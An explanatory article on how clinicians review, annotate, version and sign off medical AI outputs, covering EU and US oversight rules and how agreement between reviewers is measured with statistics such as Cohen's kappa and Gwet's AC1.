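# Clinician review of medical AI outputs: annotation, agreement between reviewers and the audit trail

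## What clinician review of AI output is and why it is required

In clinician review of AI output, a doctor, nurse or other health professional checks what an AI system has produced and accepts, changes or rejects it. Hospitals apply it to software that marks suspicious areas on scans, estimates a patient's risk, suggests diagnoses or drafts clinical documents. The clinician usually also signs, and the software stores the signature with a log of the earlier steps.

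Suppose a 71-year-old man is going home after five days in hospital with pneumonia. A language model reads his chart and drafts the discharge summary, the letter from which his family doctor learns what happened and which drugs he now takes. The draft is an *output*, which is anything an AI system shows a clinician, including a risk score or an outline on a scan. The ward doctor who checks it is the *reviewer*. She strikes out a blood thinner that the team stopped on the second day and adds a comment with the reason. Her correction is an *annotation*, a structured mark, label, correction or comment tied to a particular part of an output. She also rewrites a clumsy opening sentence, but she does not notice that the draft leaves out the repeat chest X-ray due in six weeks. She then signs the letter. *Sign-off* is the recorded act by which she takes responsibility for the letter as it stands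 when she signs, including the omission of the X-ray.

The software keeps the model's draft and the signed letter as separate *versions*, which are stored states of the document. Later changes add new versions and never overwrite existing ones. The software also keeps an *audit trail*, a time-ordered log of who or what created, viewed, changed or signed the record. A more complete system also stores the letter's *provenance*, which is the sources, software, model version and people that produced it. If the log is *tamper-evident*, an inspector can detect later changes to it, but the design does not prevent them.

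The doctor fixed one of the draft's two errors, so her *catch rate*, the share of errors that a reviewer finds and corrects, is 50% for this letter. The *edit rate*, the share of outputs that reviewers change for any reason before sign-off, is 100%. It would still be 100% if she had reworded the opening sentence and left the blood thinner in.

To measure a catch rate, researchers need to know which errors were present. They can use *planted errors*, which they put into outputs on purpose, or a *reference standard*, the answer they treat as correct when they score outputs or reviewers. In medicine the reference standard often comes from other clinicians, who may differ. *Agreement* is how often reviewers give the same judgement of the same case, with or without a correction for chance. In *adjudication*, a further reviewer or a panel settles a disagreement. The doctor may have missed the X-ray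 because the letter was fluent and she saw no reason to look. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion over contrary evidence, or to miss what the system did not flag.

Real records contain errors of this kind. Digital Trends, citing a Guardian report on findings by the patient group Healthwatch England, described an AI tool that recorded demyelination, a nerve condition linked to multiple sclerosis, for a patient whose scan showed "null demyelination", meaning none. Patients themselves were finding such mistakes. The account is third-hand and gives no rate, so it doesn't show how common the problem is, but it does show that an error can be as small as one missing word in a sentence that otherwise reads well.

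### Protecting the patient and testing the model

The ward doctor reviewed the letter to protect one patient, so she had to decide whether it was fit to send before it went out. Developers and hospitals also review outputs to find out how good a model is, or to gather judgements for improving it. This kind of review can happen weeks later, though that is usually too late to help the patients involved. Because it can wait and needs only a sample of outputs, the organisers can assign several reviewers to each case and have a panel settle disputes.

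Clinicians' sign-offs are a limited source for evaluating an AI because they record poorly what the reviewer thought, even though they are plentiful and take almost no effort to collect. Abridge, which makes the note-writing software that Kaiser Permanente has rolled out, draws on similar data from routine use. Its director of applied science said that after deployment the company monitors clinicians' edits, star ratings and written comments (HealthDay, 2026). Olawade, Plabon and colleagues (2026), in *Human in the loop artificial intelligence in healthcare*, describe the whole arrangement as a single loop in which clinicians' feedback continuously refines the model.

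When a doctor leaves a sentence in an AI draft unchanged, she may have checked it against the chart and agreed, or she may never have read it, and the stored versions look identical in both cases. Her edits are almost as hard to interpret, because a factual correction and a stylistic change leave the same kind of trace unless she labels them. Paul Boyer, a Kaiser psychotherapist quoted by HealthDay, finds that the software misses the emotional tone of a session, and he ends up correcting its notes. He also says that he can mostly ignore the tool for now. If a clinician discards the draft and writes his own note, it is unclear whether to count that as one rejection or as many corrections.

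A worse problem arises when an evaluator treats the signed letter as the reference standard. The doctor saw the draft before she formed her own view of what the letter should say, so any error she missed is now part of the standard. In the pneumonia case, the model's draft and the signed letter both omit the X-ray, so they match and the omission is scored as correct. Because only one doctor signed the letter, the evaluator also cannot tell whether a second would have agreed. When software raises alerts, clinicians sign off only on the alerts that fired, so nobody reviews the patients it wrongly failed to flag.

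Evaluators avoid some of this by setting up the cases themselves. HealthDay reported a comparison of 11 AI scribes (software that listens to a consultation and writes the note) for a possible pilot in the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for former US service members. The researchers used five simulated scenarios and found the scribes' notes broadly worse than notes written by humans, with omissions a particular worry. Edit data are likely to undercount omissions because there is no text to strike out. Five scenarios is a small test, and because the researchers withheld the vendors' names for contractual reasons, a hospital cannot look up how its own product performed.

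### What the reviewer can check against

How much a review is worth depends a good deal on what the reviewer has in front of her besides the output.

When the software marks an image, the radiologist reviewing the marks has the same image the software analyzed. She can look at the spot it outlined, compare it with last year's scan and disagree. She can also search the unmarked parts of the image, although that takes the time the software was supposed to save. She does not yet have the biopsy result or follow-up scan, which may settle the matter months later.

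Alerts and risk scores are harder to check because they concern something hidden or in the future, such as sepsis or readmission. The reviewer can confirm that the underlying blood pressure and laboratory values are right, and she can examine the patient, but she cannot look up whether "34% risk" is correct. The outcome does not always help either, because if she treats the patient and he stays well, the alarm may have been false or the treatment may have worked.

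A reviewer can partly check diagnostic advice, such as a ranked list of possible diseases. She has the history, the examination, the test results and the published guidelines, and she can follow the software's reasoning if it is shown. Without that reasoning, she can only compare the software's answer with her own.

Reviewers can, in principle, check drafted text against its source. A discharge summary can be checked against the patient's chart, though the chart may run to hundreds of entries and the summary can only be as good as the chart. A drafted reply to a patient's message can be checked against the message and the chart. But the source of a scribe's note is a conversation. Unless the system keeps the recording or a transcript, the reviewer has to rely on her memory of the visit, and by the end of a clinic she may have seen twenty patients.

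### The European duty of human oversight

Lawmakers and hospitals rely on review because they expect a clinician and a model together to do better than either alone. Olawade and colleagues conclude that they do, in both accuracy and safety, but theirs is a narrative review without pooled results or standardised data extraction, so it is weak evidence for a claim about effects. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economics institute in Mannheim, said in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea."

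The European Union has nevertheless written it into law. Article 14 of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems, a class that takes in AI medical devices that need outside certification and also software for triaging emergency patients. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* sets out what the system must enable those people to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

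- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt the system with a stop button or something similar

Article 14's clause on automation bias requires the provider only to help overseers stay aware that they may over-rely on the system. The article does not set a rate at which overseers must catch errors, or require anyone to measure one. It also does not require a second reader in medicine. It requires a second person only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

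Under Article 26(2), as the compliance guide *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* summarises it, the hospital, as deployer, must assign oversight to people with competence, training and authority. This matters because the provider can put a warning on the screen but does not control how many outputs a reviewer must clear in an hour.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 and August 2027, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", The National Law Review, July 2026). The 2027 date applies to uses that the Act lists directly, such as emergency triage. The 2028 date applies to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, which includes most medical AI devices.

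### The American test of independent review

Under the main federal rules in the United States, a clinician's ability to check AI output helps determine whether the software is a medical device, and therefore whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees it. These rules impose no general duty to check the output.

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a device. FDA's non-binding guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 29, 2026) explains the four criteria a software function must meet to be excluded. The function must not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test or a pattern from a monitor. It must work on medical information such as chart entries and guidelines. It must support or provide recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.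 It must also let the professional independently review the basis of the recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

FDA recommends that developers meet the last criterion by stating the intended user and patient population, identifying the inputs, and describing in plain language how the algorithm works, what data it is based on and how it performed in clinical studies. The output should also show what is missing or unusual for the particular patient. In one of FDA's examples, a program trained on 100,000 cases from 10 sites suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The decision is not urgent and the clinician has time to read, but FDA still counts the program as a device because the clinician cannot see which parts of the record it used, whether the validation data were independent of the development data, or which variables influenced the advice.

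Software fails FDA's fourth criterion if it supports time-critical decisions, even if nothing else is wrong with it. FDA reasons that a clinician making such a decision is unlikely to have time for independent review, and that automation bias grows under time pressure. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that FDA used to discuss this limit under the third criterion, and that it hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

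The line between device and non-device can therefore run through what looks like one product:

| Function | FDA's position |
|---|---|
| Detects and highlights abnormalities in an image | Device |
| Raises an alarm for sepsis or stroke | Device |
| Predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours | Device |
| Predicts future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | FDA does not intend to enforce device rules |
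| Summarises a radiologist's written findings and proposes a diagnosis for the clinician to finalise | FDA does not intend to enforce device rules |
| Does the same, but analyses the image itself | Device |
| Gathers care instructions, medication needs and follow-up for discharge papers | Not a device, if the clinician can review the basis |

The software that drafted the pneumonia letter is similar to the software in the last row, but it does more than gather instructions because it writes the whole letter. The test in every row depends on what the software's maker intends and what the software shows the clinician. It does not depend on whether clinicians read the explanation.

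### AI scribes and the 2026 health-IT rule

AI scribes mostly fall outside these requirements. FDA does not mention them in the guidance, and Digital Trends reported that US regulators have chosen not to classify them as medical devices. A tool that only writes down what was said makes no recommendation for a clinician to review. If its maker adds suggested diagnoses or orders, that function would presumably have to meet the four criteria. Raj Ratwani, who studies how people interact with technology at the MedStar Health hospital system, said in the article HealthDay carried that no federal safeguard exists to vet scribe software. For these tools, the clinician's reading of the note is often the patient's main protection.

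Another set of federal rules did give reviewers information about predictive tools. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic health record software. From January 2025, certified products that offered a predictive tool had to make 31 "source attributes" available to users. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these included who built and funded the tool, the data it was trained on, its known risks and how well it performed. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds that users were to get a plain-language description on the screen or through a link. The attributes covered much the same information that FDA thinks a clinician needs for independent review.

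ONC has now withdrawn the requirement. It proposed the change in December 2025 and published the final rule, known as HTI-5, on October 28, 2026, effective December 28. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* reports that ONC removed 14 of 60 certification criteria, rather than the 34 it had proposed, and kept the privacy and security criteria, including those on audit logs. But it dropped the source attributes and the requirement that developers manage the risks of their predictive tools. Developers can also attest to their design process instead of reporting formal usability tests of their designs.

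ONC relied partly on developers' reports that most clinical users had not engaged with the source attributes. Developers bore the cost of the requirement, so they are not neutral. But if they are right, their reports are also evidence against FDA's test, which depends on much the same kind of disclosure. The American Hospital Association had asked ONC to keep the information, calling it critical to trust and patient safety.

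Hospitals that want the capabilities ONC removed from its certification requirements will now have to negotiate for many of them. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) advises providers to review their software contracts, since many of these capabilities will depend on contracts and market expectations. More changes may follow, as ONC has started work on another rule, HTI-6, and could propose it before the end of 2026.

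## How a model output becomes a signed, versioned record

European and American regulators care whether a clinician can check an output, but they largely leave hospitals and software makers to run the check. A full review begins when a person or a rule selects the outputs to check. The software shows each output beside its source, and a reviewer annotates it. Sometimes a second reviewer follows, and an adjudicator settles disagreements. A clinician then signs, and someone may have to amend the signed text later. The software has to store a record at each step, because nobody can reliably reconstruct it afterwards.

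### Choosing the outputs to review

The ward doctor in the pneumonia case reviews every letter she signs, so she has no choice to make. Imaging software that runs in the background needs a rule for choosing studies. PACS-AI, an open-source platform that hospitals install on their own servers, checks the hospital's image archive about once a minute and picks studies by scan type, site, care pathway and consent. Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues (2026), several of whom built the platform, describe its use at six hospitals in *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform*. At the Montreal Heart Institute, three models that read angiograms (X-ray films of the heart's arteries) received 413 studies between June 6 and July 22, 2026. These produced 607 jobs, of which 92 failed, all because the study had no images of the kind the model needed. The platform records why it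 skipped a run or why a run failed, so that a cardiologist who finds no result can tell whether the model found nothing or never ran.

When reviewers check only a sample of outputs, the sampling method determines what can be concluded from their verdicts. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), which concerns software that extracts data from clinical-trial protocols, two experts split the 40 items on which the model was least confident, and both checked another 24 items chosen at random. They agreed with the model on 35 of the 40 low-confidence items and all 24 random ones. A hospital short of reviewers will find more errors per hour by checking low-confidence items, but only the random items can be used to estimate the overall error rate. Finding no errors in 24 random items is still compatible with an error rate of about one in ten.

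Researchers can also sample both outputs that an automated checker flagged and outputs that it passed, which reveals the checker's misses as well as its false alarms. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), physicians reviewed 100 AI-drafted replies to patients, 50 from each group. Because this even split is artificial, the share of bad drafts among the 100 is not the share that patients would receive.

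Kadoury and colleagues found that clinicians who choose which cases to review pick flagged and disputed cases more often than cases where they agree with the model. The researchers warn that agreement rates from such reviews are biased estimates of accuracy.

### Showing the output beside its source

The review screen in *CliniCIRCA* (2026), a system that turns mental health records into patient timelines, shows the full discharge summary next to the events the model extracted, listed in the order they appear in the summary. For each event, the reviewer separately rates the timing, the certainty, the faithfulness to the text and whether the model invented anything. The reviewer also records how many events the model missed and which passages they come from, so the annotation for an omission points to the source instead of the output. In the pneumonia letter, a reviewer could have recorded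 the missing chest X-ray only by marking the chart entry where it was requested.

The *CliniCIRCA* software requires reviewers to fill in every rating before they move on. It also has a button that confirms all events at once when all are correct. Both features are sensible in a research project with long queues. On a ward, pressing that button once would record the doctor's approval of every event, whether or not the doctor had read them.

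Designers also have to decide what to hide from reviewers. The clinicians in *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) read three AI reports on each case in random order, under the names Alpha, Beta and Gamma, so that they could not favour a particular model. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), an audit of the decisions AI systems make on the way to a diagnosis, reviewers judge the original error first and can write their own correction before they see a model-drafted one. A stored correction written this way is free of the model's wording. This is harder to arrange for a discharge letter, because the draft is usually already on the screen when the doctor opens the letter.

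### The parts of a usable annotation

A note reading "wrong drug" at the foot of a letter may be enough for a colleague on the same ward that morning, but anyone using it months later needs more information. Suppose the blood thinner in the pneumonia letter was apixaban, which the man takes to prevent strokes. A complete annotation of that line would have seven parts.

| Part | The ward doctor's correction | What goes wrong without it |
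|---|---|---|
| Exact place | The words "Apixaban 5 mg twice daily: continue" | Nobody knows which drug she meant |
| Label from a written guide | Wrong drug status | Analysts cannot count it with similar errors |
| Severity | Clinically significant | A misplaced comma counts as much as a bleeding risk |
| Reason | The team stopped it after he coughed up blood | A second reviewer cannot check it against the chart |
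| Reviewer | Her name and role | There is nobody to ask |
| Time | March 7, 09:40 | Nobody can tell which test results she could have seen |
| Version of the output | Version 1, the model's draft | Her mark may end up on text she never read |

The exact place an annotation marks can be a span of text or, on an image, a point, a box or a traced outline. Rao (2024), in *A Radiologist’s Perspective of Medical Annotations for AI Programs*, advises matching precision to the clinical use. A loose box around a placenta is acceptable if the question is where the placenta lies. A tumour needs a more precise measurement, because the choice between surgery and a more conservative treatment may depend on its size.

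Labels depend on the instructions annotators follow. Rao, a radiologist at Philips, recommends first trying a written plan on a small set of images, training annotators with illustrated examples, and keeping each version of the plan as labels change, since the people on a project also change. For *CliniCARE-Bench*, two clinicians vetted the criteria for each of 25 review tasks. The benchmark also tags each rule as coming from a named guideline or policy, established clinical knowledge, or a choice by the benchmark's makers. A reviewer who objects to a rule can then see where it came from.

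In *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters*, Deschepper, Rogge and Colpaert (2026) asked 31 Flemish clinicians to assess AI summaries of 30 discharge letters and to mark the faulty passage whenever they judged an item wrong. Many ignored the marking instructions despite having a manual, a live demonstration with a recording, and support by phone and email. The researchers could not analyse the marks. One instruction to the model, "show temporary medication", was also ambiguous. Clinicians read it in different ways and disagreed about summaries that were not necessarily wrong.

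A short scale may be enough for rating the severity of errors. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), a breast cancer specialist classified each of a model's answers as correct, a clinically insignificant error or a clinically significant error, meaning one that could influence diagnosis, treatment or management.

Annotation times are easy to over-interpret. Deschepper and colleagues recorded when each clinician started and finished, but the clinicians took breaks, so the times could not show how long anyone had worked.

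### A quick rating and a full annotation

Complete annotations take time that clinicians may not have. PACS-AI asks for very little: a reader rates an output while looking at it, and a negative rating opens a questionnaire with fixed reasons. In the 13 weeks to August 3, 2026, readers at the Montreal Heart Institute gave 638 ratings, covering 14.9% of the reports the models returned. They were positive in 498 cases (78.1%). The 140 negative ratings had these reasons:

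| Reason | Ratings |
|---|---|
| Missed a clinically relevant finding | 41 |
| Reader disagreed with a measurement | 33 |
| Unclear or verbose text | 24 |
| Wrong image series or wrong side of the body | 19 |
| Too slow | 14 |
| Other | 9 |

Kadoury and colleagues argue that fixed fields are more useful than free text because staff can use them to recalibrate a model or document its performance for regulators. The list separates a missed finding from a complaint about speed, which a single approval rate would combine. The positive ratings come without a reason, so they are as hard to interpret as an unedited sentence in a draft. Because about 85% of reports were unrated, the 78.1% does not measure accuracy. When a model draws an outline, PACS-AI also stores the reader's changes to it with the model version. Developers learn more from these edits because they can see where the outline was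 wrong and by how much.

The workflow in *A Semantic Model of Genetic Evidence* (Bouzinier and Etin, 2026) turns genetics papers into structured evidence that might later help clinicians interpret a patient's gene variants. Every assertion must have a source span, which consists of a page number and a short phrase that a reader can search for. The software rejects an annotation if any assertion lacks one. All 95 assertions in the pilot have a span, but Bouzinier and Etin note that this is a consequence of the rule and not a finding. The rule cannot establish that the passage supports the assertion, so a person still has to read the passage.

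The pilot covered six papers. One geneticist annotated four of them by hand. Where a standard term replaced his free text, the record kept his original wording beside it. An AI assistant drafted annotations for the other two papers and flagged six mappings it rated as uncertain and six assumptions with little support in the text. One of the authors then reviewed the nine drafted items, approving one as it stood and three with minor flags, editing five and rejecting none. Most edits concerned classification and credibility ratings. The reviewer also added two items missing from the drafts, including one paper's main claim.

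This is weak evidence that the method works, and Bouzinier and Etin call it a feasibility study. Only one person annotated the hand-made set, so they could not measure agreement between annotators. The reviewer of the AI drafts was an expert in data curation, not genetics, and checked that the drafts were faithful to the source and followed the rules, but did not assess the science. The reviewer also used Claude Opus 4.8, which had drafted one of the two papers, so the review may have missed errors that the model was also prone to miss when drafting.

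### When the model runs again

Suppose the software stores the position of the ward doctor's annotation as "characters 412 to 450" of the letter. A laboratory result arrives, and the model redrafts the letter with an extra sentence near the top. Characters 412 to 450 now fall on the paracetamol line, so the screen shows her "wrong drug status" label against paracetamol, even though its status was correct.

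Storing the words as well as their position lets the software search for them in the new draft. If the model has now written "Apixaban: on hold", the search fails, and the software can't safely determine whether the new wording resolves her objection. It should leave the annotation on the old version, show that it belongs to an earlier draft, and ask her to look again. Approvals need even more care than objections, because an approval that is carried forward automatically can cover a sentence nobody has read.

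A model can also produce a different output from the same input. Language models usually pick words partly at random. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) ran an auditing model five times on every item with identical instructions and used a supermajority vote to reduce the noise. In imaging, Kadoury and colleagues saw results change between versions of PyTorch, a common software library for running models, because some versions processed the images differently. They now ship each model with ten benchmark exams, which every hospital runs before deployment to confirm that it gets the same predictions. The system therefore needs to store the software build as well as the model's name. It also needs to store the output itself, since running the model again may not reproduce it.

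In the genetic-evidence pilot, the AI assistant also drafted evidence items for one paper twice, before and after the authors revised their protocol. The first draft contained five items and the second contained three. Verdicts on the three items cannot be matched one-to-one with the original five, and the authors kept both drafts in their repository.

### Second reviewers and adjudication

Independent double review is one of several ways a hospital can get more than one opinion on a model output. Two people judge the same output without seeing each other's marks, and the system stores both complete sets. This takes the most reviewing time per case, but it gives a fair measure of agreement. It does not protect against an error that both people miss.

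Sequential review is closer to how hospitals already work, with a senior doctor checking a junior's corrections. The second reviewer sees the first reviewer's marks and can concentrate on them. But if she adds nothing, the record cannot show whether she reached the same view independently or deferred to her colleague.

A panel discusses a case until it reaches a single answer. This suits hard cases in which reviewers have different relevant knowledge, but getting three specialists into one meeting is expensive, and a confident member may sway the others. The panel should store each member's pre-discussion vote, because otherwise a bare majority and a unanimous decision look the same in the record.

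Some designs record a clinician's verdict both before and after the clinician sees other verdicts. In *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), which covers matching patients to clinical trials, a clinician first gave an independent verdict. If it differed from a reference panel's, the screen showed the panel's verdict and the reasoning of its five judges, and the clinician reconsidered. Because the first verdict was already in the record, a reader can tell which views changed after the clinician saw the panel's reasons. Only one clinician took part, and that clinician did not reconsider cases where the verdicts agreed.

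That last limitation is common, since most organisers send only disputes to adjudication. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, measured what such a rule leaves out. Health professionals, students training for those professions and AI researchers marked factual errors in chatbot answers to medical questions, section by section. GPT-5 searched the same answers for errors. The researchers then sent 834 sections to adjudicators:

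- 402 on which the first reviewers disagreed among themselves
- 389 that only GPT-5 had flagged
- 35 with a planted error that everyone had missed, including GPT-5
- 8 that the first reviewers had marked as wrong and GPT-5 had not

If the researchers had adjudicated only the disputes among first reviewers, the 389 and the 35 would have gone into the reference standard as correct. The adjudicators found errors in most of the pool. An individual first reviewer had found 21% of the errors, measured against the standard that included the medical experts' rulings. The true figure may be even lower, because sections that nobody flagged never reached an adjudicator. Not all the first reviewers were clinicians, but Cecil and Freedman report low figures for each of the three groups.

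The medical adjudicators first judged each section, then revised their judgement after reading comments from the earlier reviewers and GPT-5. Some who had initially seen no error changed their minds. The comments may have pointed out a real error, or persuaded them of one that wasn't there. In 12% of first judgements, the experts needed more research before they could decide, so an adjudication form should include that option. When two medical experts judged the same section, they disagreed 19% of the time. An adjudicated answer is therefore still a judgement that another expert might dispute, and the system should keep the opinions it overrode.

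### One medication line in four versions

Medication was the weakest part of the summaries that Deschepper and colleagues tested. Clinicians judged 68% of medication items correct, compared with 78% across all sections. Most of the invented content concerned whether a drug had been started, stopped or changed. In one case the model listed vitamin D as "unchanged" although it was not in the discharge medication.

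The apixaban line has an error of this type. Suppose the hospital adds a pharmacist to read the medication list after the ward doctor has corrected it, and a consultant to settle disagreements.

| Version | Author and time | Text of the line | Stored reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model, March 7, 08:10 | Apixaban 5 mg twice daily: continue | None; source is the admission drug list |
| 2 | Ward doctor, March 7, 09:40 | Apixaban: stopped | Coughed up blood on March 3 |
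| 3 | Consultant, March 7, 11:15 | Apixaban 5 mg twice daily: paused on March 3, restart on March 10 if no further bleeding | Pharmacist objected that the chart records a pause; he still needs protection from stroke |
| 4 | Consultant, March 13, 14:30 | Apixaban: do not take; clinic will decide on March 20 | Bled again on March 12, after restarting |

The storage is append-only, so version 2 stays in the record although it was wrong. The software shows the newest version as current and links each version to its predecessor. If the consultant later regrets version 4, she adds a version 5, even if its text matches version 3.

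*VirtualTrialHarness* (2026), which helps researchers run simulated trials on patient records, records the order of versions and the earlier decisions and outputs each version depends on. With such links, a hospital could see that it had printed the patient's medicines leaflet from version 3 and replace it when version 4 appeared.

The ward doctor signs the letter at 11:20 on March 7, and her sign-off must be recorded against version 3. If she opened the letter at 11:10 and her screen did not refresh, she is looking at version 2. The software should compare the version on her screen with the one she is about to sign and stop her if they differ. One way to do this is to store a hash, a short code that is computed from the content and changes when the content does. *GAZE* (2025), a non-medical system for reviewing video, stores a hash of the item with every review action, along with the time,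 the reviewer, the state before and after, and a reason code.

Version 4 needs its own sign-off and has to reach everyone who received version 3, above all the patient and his family doctor. Storing the amendment does not send it to them, so the family doctor may still be working from the old letter even if the hospital's version history is flawless.

If the hospital kept only the latest text, the record would show an instruction not to take apixaban and a patient who took it from March 10 to March 12. A reader might blame the patient or his family doctor, who were both following version 3. Keeping the model's draft as well would not fix this, and could mislead anyone evaluating the model. Compared with version 4, the draft looks wrong partly because of a bleed that happened five days after the model wrote it. The fair comparison is with version 3, the text at discharge. The two-version record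 would also omit the ward doctor's mistaken correction and the fact that the pharmacist noticed it, so the hospital would have no evidence on whether the pharmacist's check was worth paying for.

Reference standards need versions for the same reason. The auditing model in *Scalable Stewardship* reviewed 1,047 stored answers in MedCalc-Bench, a test of medical calculations, and a physician spot-checked seven of the answers it had flagged as likely errors. When researchers correct such an answer, a model that matched the old one loses a point. Scores from before and after the correction are comparable only if each is stored with the version of the answers used to calculate it.

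## How agreement between reviewers is measured

Cecil and Freedman's medical experts disagreed on 19% of the answer sections that two of them judged, so they agreed on 81%. Whether that is good agreement depends on how often they would have agreed by chance. If each expert had marked half the sections as wrong, chance agreement would have been 50%, and 81% would be a respectable result. If each had marked only one section in ten as wrong, chance agreement would have been 82%, slightly higher than the experts' actual agreement.

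### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Suppose two doctors separately judge the same 100 drafted discharge letters and call each one acceptable or unsafe.

| | Second doctor accepts | Second doctor says unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doctor accepts | 90 | 4 | 94 |
| First doctor says unsafe | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

Percent agreement is the share of drafts on which they give the same judgement: 90 plus 2 out of 100, or 92%.

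Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, corrects this figure for chance. Chance agreement is what the two doctors would reach if each kept her own rate of "unsafe" verdicts but scattered them over the drafts without reading. Both would accept a draft with probability 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.8836, and both would call it unsafe with probability 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.0036. Together that makes 0.8872. Kappa is then

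(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.92 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872) = 0.29

The numerator of kappa is how much the doctors' agreement exceeded the level expected by chance, and the denominator is the most it could have exceeded that level. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less.

Now suppose the drafts are much worse. Both doctors accept 46, both call 46 unsafe, and each calls another 4 unsafe that the other accepts. They still agree on 92%, but each now calls half the drafts unsafe, so chance agreement is only 0.50 and kappa is 0.42 / 0.50 = 0.84.

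### Why rare errors pull kappa down

The same 92% means much less when unsafe drafts are rare, because the doctors have little opportunity to disagree. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, explain this by asking how low agreement could have gone. In the first table each doctor objects to six drafts, so they can disagree on at most 12, and agreement cannot fall below 88%. Their 92% is only a third of the way from that minimum to 100%. In the second table agreement could have been as low as 0%.

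Measuring agreement on the unsafe class alone shows the problem without any correction for chance. This agreement is twice the number of drafts that both doctors called unsafe, divided by their combined number of "unsafe" verdicts, which gives 4 / 12, or 33%. For acceptable drafts, it is 180 / 188, or 96%. In the balanced table, both figures are 92%. *Clinicians’ Agreement on Extrapulmonary Radiographic Findings in Chest X-Rays* reports a similar gap among real reviewers, with average agreement of 0.25 on the presence of a finding and 0.97 on its absence.

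When errors are rare, kappa mostly reflects how well reviewers agree about the errors, which is what a hospital wants to know. Suppose the two doctors read another 900 drafts and both accept every one. Percent agreement rises to 99.2%, but agreement on the unsafe class stays at 33% and kappa rises only from 0.29 to 0.33. A low kappa can therefore accompany high percent agreement without any fault in the statistic, though researchers often call the combination a paradox.

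The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed a different correction, called AC1. It has the same form as kappa, but its chance term is 2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the average share of "unsafe" verdicts. Here p is 0.06, the chance term is 0.1128, and AC1 is (0.92 − 0.1128) / (1 − 0.1128) = 0.91. Gwet reasoned that reviewers guess on only some cases, and that lopsided verdicts suggest they are guessing on few cases.

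Vach and Gerke object that this chance term is the probability that two independent reviewers *disagree*. This probability shrinks as errors become rarer, so for the same percent agreement, AC1 goes up while kappa goes down. The objection matters in practice. If our two doctors had each called six drafts unsafe but never the same one, kappa would be −0.06 and AC1 would still be 0.86. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* similarly finds that AC1 stays very close to percent agreement when all the agreement falls on one verdict.

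There is also a reasonable case for using AC1. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* recommends it over kappa once one outcome makes up more than about 60% of cases. The best argument for it comes from *Rater Dependence in Emergency Department Catheter-Appropriateness Audits* (Çetin and Danış, 2026), in which three emergency physicians used a ten-item checklist to judge whether 117 patients had needed a urinary catheter. One physician recorded a neurogenic bladder (loss of bladder control from nerve damage) in 44 patients and another in none. Kappa was about zero for that item, but also for end-of-life care, where the physicians almost never disagreed because very few patients qualified. AC1 was lowest for the two most disputed items, so an auditor would notice them.

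Another result from the same audit closely resembles our first table. One physician and the senior rater gave the same overall verdict on 92.3% of patients, with an AC1 of 0.916, but kappa was 0.169 and agreement on the "inappropriate" verdict was 18.2%. The senior rater judged ten catheters inappropriate, while the physician judged only one inappropriate. AC1 correctly reflects their agreement on most patients, but it is a poor guide to whether two people would catch the same problem.

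Percent agreement and AC1 can even rise when a reviewer stops checking the drafts. If the second doctor accepts all 100, percent agreement rises to 94% and AC1 to 0.94, while kappa drops to zero. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which concerns social media comments about AI harms, reports a kappa of 0.000 for sets in which one annotator always chose the dominant answer. It treats the zero as a distortion and relies on AC1 and percent agreement instead. That may be reasonable for its data, but in a safety review such a zero deserves attention, because a reviewer who never objects hasn't shown that she can tell a bad draft from a good one.

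A report on two reviewers should therefore include the four counts in the table, so that readers can calculate the other statistics themselves. It should also give agreement separately for the unsafe and the acceptable drafts, and kappa with its confidence interval. It can reasonably include AC1 as well, but not in place of these figures.

### Grades, panels and missing ratings

Cohen's kappa is meant for two fixed reviewers who both judge every case. Researchers often use it for other designs, and *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) warns that this makes the result invalid and that nothing alerts the user to the problem.

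| Review design | Statistic | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Two reviewers, ordered grades such as "none, minor, serious" | Weighted kappa | Gives part credit for near misses |
| Several reviewers per case, always the same number, unordered labels | Fleiss' kappa | Counts how many pairs of reviewers agree, corrected for chance |
| Missing ratings, or a varying number of reviewers | Krippendorff's alpha | Compares observed disagreement with chance disagreement |
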